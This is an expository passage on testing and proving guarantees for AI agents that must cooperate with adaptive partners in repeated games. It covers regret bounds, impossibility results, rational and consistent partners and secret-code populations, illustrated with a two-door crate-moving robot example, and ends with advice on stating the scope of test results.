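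Learning becomes feasible if the partner responds similarly to similar policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume that the partner behaves the same way in a given state and step whenever the agent's recent policies agree there. Regret over T episodes then grows in proportion to √T, so average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Their algorithms need a manageable number of episodes, but some of the calculations search the entire set of policies, which is exponentially large. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) obtains a similar rate for tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state, provided the partner's response varies smoothly with the agent's policy. It also covers partners whose memory is unlimited but fades geometrically.

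A tester can check for this kind of similarity by slightly changing the tested agent's policy in one part of the task and observing whether the partner's behaviour changes in other parts. If it often does, results with one policy don't reliably predict results with a slightly different one.

### How much the worst case matters

The partners in the impossibility proof are unusual teammates. One of them predicts when the learner will give up and waits slightly longer, which also lowers its own payoff if the payoff is shared. Few designers would build such a partner on purpose. But the theorem still points to a real difficulty, because a partner can require more and more patience without being designed to, as fictitious play does.

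Some of the partners cannot be written as computer programs. If the learner may have privately decided to commit, the probability that it will switch may never reach the level the partner is waiting for, and then the partner's calculation never ends. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could achieve zero regret with every computable open-ended partner. There is still little reason for optimism about existing methods, because most published algorithms, according to Loftin and Oliehoek, either always commit or always keep exploring. The partners for both kinds can be written as programs, since a program can carry out the calculation for a learner that always explores, and the partner for a learner that always commits needs only the number of a round and a target action.

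The theorem also concerns guarantees that hold for every partner, while a test can estimate how well an agent performs across a population. Suppose a company draws 60 robots at random from its customers' warehouses and its agent works well with all of them. The company can then be 95% confident that the agent fails with no more than about 5% of the robots in those warehouses. With 300 robots and no failures, the limit is about 1%. If the 60 partners came from one training procedure, the same calculation would apply only to partners which that procedure produces.

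### Partners that adapt for a reason

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest considering only partners that adapt rationally, and they describe two versions of this idea. In one, computational rationality, a partner plays a best response to its beliefs about the agent and, if several strategies are equally good, uses the one that needs the smallest program. A robot that thinks its partner is equally likely to favour either door has a reason to watch its partner and follow.

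The other version limits the depth of the partner's reasoning, using levels like those described earlier. Here, level 0 consists of partners that ignore the agent's behaviour, so adaptation begins at level 1. A tester would specify the highest level the pool covers. In 2022, neither version came with an algorithm or a guarantee. Training with partners of limited depth is not enough by itself, since SyKLRBR trains this way and still collapsed in the Task-Relay experiment.

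*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) makes the idea of a rational partner more precise by defining a class of "socially intelligent" agents with two properties. Each agent is consistent, meaning it has low regret whatever its partner does. Any two agents in the class are also compatible, meaning that together they do about as well as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. One such agent follows an agreed convention as long as its regret stays low, and otherwise switches permanently to a general learning rule.

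Consistency is very useful if both agents know that they share a payoff. If the tested agent always goes left in the two-door crate game, every crate on which the partner goes right adds 10 points to the partner's external regret, so a consistent partner cannot go right often. Multiplicative weights, a learning rule that shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more, has an expected external regret of at most √(½ T ln N) when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For two doors and 100 crates, this bound is 5.9 crates' worth of points, so the robots can expect to move at least 94 crates together.

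The partners in the impossibility proof are not consistent, because they may keep playing at random with an agent that has settled on one action. Many ordinary teammates are not consistent either. A robot that can use only the right-hand door would have very high regret with an agent that always goes left, and so would a trained partner that has learned only some of the conventions when the agent follows a different one. Testers therefore need to check that a partner is consistent before they assume it.

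Cooperation is harder if the agents do not know each other's payoffs. A population might begin every game with a secret code, a sequence of actions that its members recognise, and stop cooperating with anyone who gets it wrong. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, use such codes to prove that consistency and compatibility together do not ensure cooperation at a first meeting. If the code lasts k rounds and the agent has seen M different openings in recordings of the population, it fails to gain acceptance with probability

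(1 − 1/N^k)(1 − M/N^(2k)).

With two actions and a five-round code, an agent that has seen no recordings fails 97% of the time, compared with 48% for an agent that has seen half of the 1,024 possible openings.

Loftin and colleagues propose that the agent imitate members of the population only long enough to get past the opening and establish good joint play. It then commits to a strategy chosen so that the partner's best reply earns the partner at least as much, on average, as the opening did. A consistent partner will respond well to this commitment. The main factor in the amount of data required is N^(2(k+1)), where N is the number of actions and k is the number of rounds of imitation. With two actions, this is 4,096 for five rounds and about 4.4 trillion for 20. The guarantee covers the partner's payoff, so a tester should measure the tested agent's payoff separately.

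Another line of work concerns partners that reason by Bayes' rule. Each player's beliefs must give some probability to the other's true strategy, but that strategy depends on the other's beliefs about the first player, so the requirement is circular. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about strategies in the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. A program can approximate these strategies ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close it has come. An equilibrium can also be a poor convention, as when both robots in the crate game settle on the right-hand door.

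### Stating the scope of a result

Like these guarantees, a test score depends on which partners are allowed, how much they remember and how long the game lasts. A report should therefore state the class of partners, how the tester chose them, what they remember, the number of rounds, the starting conditions and the performance measure. It should also name any important kind of partner that the test left out.

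Suppose the company tests the prober with ten bounded-memory partners, whose memories range from one crate to ten. The prober earns the best possible return with all of them. This summary claims too much:

> The prober cooperates reliably with unknown adaptive partners.

A partner with a memory of 16 crates is enough to refute it. The following statement claims only what the test supports:

In runs of 100 crates that began at the right-hand door, the prober earned the best achievable return with each of ten partners. Each partner remembered only the prober's last m choices, with m from 1 to 10, and played a best response to them. The test included no partners with longer memories, limited repertoires or learning rules of their own.
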